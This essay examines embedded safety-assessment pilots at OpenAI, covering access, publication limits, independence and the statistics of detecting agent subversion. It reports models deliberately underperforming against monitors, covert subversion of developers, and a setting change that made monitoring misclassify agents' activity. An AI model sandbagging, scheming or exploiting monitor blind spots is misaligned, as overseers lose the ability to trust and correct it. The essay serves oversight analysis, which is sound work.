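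Some evidence suggests that this kind of access works. During a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, a METR researcher found that changing a single setting caused the company's monitoring to misclassify agents' activity, which made anyone much less likely to check that activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### The four pilots

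OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations and sets common rules, including on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Main question | Team and duration | What it can examine | Publication |
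|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact for confidentiality |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Interpretability researchers | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |
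| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | First of two planned assessments; the second covers monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's common rules |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents | One report, which OpenAI may redact, with no results on internal-only models |

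Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining, so it could look for the kind of cause that the Hugging Face investigation did not cover.

Apollo's assessment has the broadest question. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

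1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect any reasoning about it.

Training records could help evaluators check the first and fourth claims, for which METR's Frontier Risk Report had to rely on the companies' assurances. For example, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An evaluator with only the finished model would have been very unlikely to discover this error.

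Goodfire's work differs from an independent assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Even so, the project is a rare case of outsiders studying the inside of a closed model.

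### What these terms would mean for a capability test

The four main questions do not include how capable a model is. Some of the same terms would be very useful to an evaluator measuring a time horizon or running a cyber range, and others would be a serious obstacle.

The evaluators would have a lot of time by past standards. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and Apollo's four months are more than 80, compared with the EU Code's example of 20. Raw chains of thought would help evaluators find cheating and sandbagging, but they may become less reliable. OpenAI found that its Astra model could deliberately underperform when prompted, even against monitors designed to catch this. Checkpoints from throughout a training run would let evaluators see when an ability first appeared. OpenAI also pays for Transluce's computing, so a small token budget might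 be less of a problem.

The main obstacle is the restriction on publishing results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. If an evaluator working under this rule found that an unreleased model had a time horizon of 100 hours, it could tell OpenAI but not the public, who would presumably have to wait until the model was released. This would defeat much of the purpose of testing restricted models.

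Working on the developer's premises also makes it harder to protect private tests. Transluce may use some of its own tools and evaluations on devices that OpenAI provides. METR, which keeps most of its software tasks private, would need firm assurances before putting them on a developer's machines. Transluce's published terms don't mention access to a version of the model without safeguards, which a test of hacking or biology would need.

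A year earlier, OpenAI had described third-party assessments as a way to check claims about capabilities and safeguards. The pilots add to those assessments but can't replace them.

### The September pledge and the critics

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. Ten days later, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

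The pilots do not meet the pledge, according to the evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought that might be a fair description of the Accord, but saw the omission as a sign of retreat from the stronger promise. He was also glad that the pilots were happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them.

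Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who reads a team's messages can learn about problems that nobody thought to put in a formal document.

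OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Both sides could be right, because deep access to a few systems is still not the access an employee has. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, and the terms of that assessment will show whether the November pilots were a first step.

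In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI's announcement had promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, so the company may not have broken its written terms. But if the scope stays this narrow, Apollo can't answer its four questions for OpenAI's models in general, and could at best say that one part of one training run did not reward subversion.

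Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilots, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The December dispute is about access. It will be hard to judge how much the findings influence decisions until an evaluator reports something that OpenAI would prefer not to act on.

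### Talking to employees

Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

If an approved engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only after getting a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or finding proof in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to make a statement and the logs don't settle the question, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

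The rule has some merit, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement puts the company on record in a way a casual remark does not. But an employee who wants to report a problem that management would rather keep quiet can't do so privately unless they are on the approved list.

This became more worrying on 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated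 with METR, but that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, OpenAI's staff now have a reason to be careful with evaluators. The approved list may help the people on it, who know they are allowed to talk. Everyone else is likely to be more cautious than before, and some of them may know about problems that the approved staff have missed.

### Seven design choices

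Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an embedded assessment begins. Their recommendations provide a useful standard for the pilots:

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Mostly alignment, with some work on monitoring |
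| How do they gather information? | The same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons given for any refusal | Selected models and records; Apollo needs approval to speak to staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | At times agreed with OpenAI |
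| What terms apply? | Agreed in advance, covering access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, with a broader redaction right |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government body | Transluce can go to executives and an independent board committee |

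The pilots do best on the last question. Transluce can take a disagreement directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Somebody outside OpenAI's management will therefore see findings that the public can't, but the committee is part of the foundation and has no duty to share them with anyone else.

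The largest gap is the lack of continuous access. A finding from December may be out of date by February, and only an evaluator who still has access can check whether a promised fix worked. Short pilots are a reasonable start, and Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim measure, but not as equivalent to continuous access.

### Trade secrets, legal risk and cost

Developers' most obvious objection is that evaluators inside the company will learn its secrets, some by accident. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about a new training method and later go to work for a competitor. Besides the access controls described earlier, Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, checking their notes before they leave, and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before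 accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The paper argues that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

This answer is convincing for planned access to particular systems. Sensitive tests may even be safer on site than over the internet, where an attacker could steal an evaluator's login. The answer is less convincing for unplanned discoveries, which the paper claims are one of the main benefits of embedded assessments. If a company keeps evaluators away from unrelated work to protect its trade secrets, they also won't overhear that a team has been running agents without monitoring.

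Embedded assessments also carry a legal risk, because a court could order a developer to hand over an evaluator's findings, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While these assessments are voluntary, only companies that invite evaluators in take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept it, since an assessment that could never embarrass them would provide little assurance. That seems right, but they also suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication, which would repeat the most serious weakness of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

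Cost is a smaller problem for OpenAI than for the evaluators. The Hugging Face investigation took 18 person-days on site and about $400,000 in API credits, mostly because the researchers needed AI to get through so much text. OpenAI has said that the incident itself caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment with even a modest chance of preventing another such incident is probably worth the money.

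Skilled people are harder to find. Apollo's pilot will take up to 24 person-months, and few organisations have staff who can do this work. Charnock and colleagues recognise that evaluators may have to move staff away from pre-release testing. This would be a loss, because capability tests already suffer from short access periods and too few hard tasks. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase the number of evaluators, but training people will take time, and developers will compete to hire them.

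### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Evaluators can avoid the simplest conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, but both still depend on OpenAI for computing. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from several of the companies. Credits are a weaker incentive than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. However, an evaluator that has built its methods around hundreds of thousands of dollars of free computing would find it hard to give up.

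MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised the idea of pooled industry funding. If every developer paid into a common fund and someone else decided how to spend it, no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company. The fund would also let evaluators pay for their own computing.

Pooled funding would not solve the problem of access, which is probably more important. While drafting the Hugging Face report, METR's researchers knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls about editing and redaction. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing all this, but even a well-funded evaluator would face the same pressure as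 long as the company could decline to invite it back.

OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Countries similarly have to consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, but those inspections rest on formal agreements between states and the agency. The EU Code and Illinois's audit law give outside evaluators some standing of their own, though neither creates a general right to work inside a developer.

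The paper proposes agreeing terms in advance, leaving the evaluator with editorial control and requiring it to say whether redactions affected its conclusions. These terms protect an assessment once it has begun, but they do little to keep an evaluator from losing the next one. Preventing that would probably take either a law or a public commitment to keep evaluators in place for several years.

### When access becomes evidence

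An evaluator with a desk, a badge and a company laptop may still be unable to support a conclusion, either because it saw too little or because it can't publish what it saw.

Apollo's third claim, that models never attempted subversion during internal use, can require a lot of evidence. An evaluator might read 1,300 randomly chosen transcripts, about as many as in the Hugging Face investigation, and find no attempts. If the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.23%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.23%. If the company ran 30,000 agents, as many as 69 of them could still have tried.

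That calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises every attempt. METR found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught 80% of the behaviour they were looking for on average, compared with 52% without it. At those detection rates, the limit rises to about 0.29% (87 agents) with access to the reasoning and about 0.44% (133 agents) without it.

A larger problem is that the evaluator may not get a random sample. If OpenAI chooses which transcripts to provide, or provides only those from one part of one model's training, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the rest. The Hugging Face attack took place in a set of tests that the company's main monitors did not cover, so a sample drawn only from monitored traffic would not have included it. An evaluator needs to know how the company selected the records and what it left out, and should be able to draw its own sample.

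Readers have the same problem, since they depend on what the evaluators report. Transluce will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo can explain which questions it was unable to assess. These disclosures let readers tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or was unable to look, but they don't replace the missing evidence.
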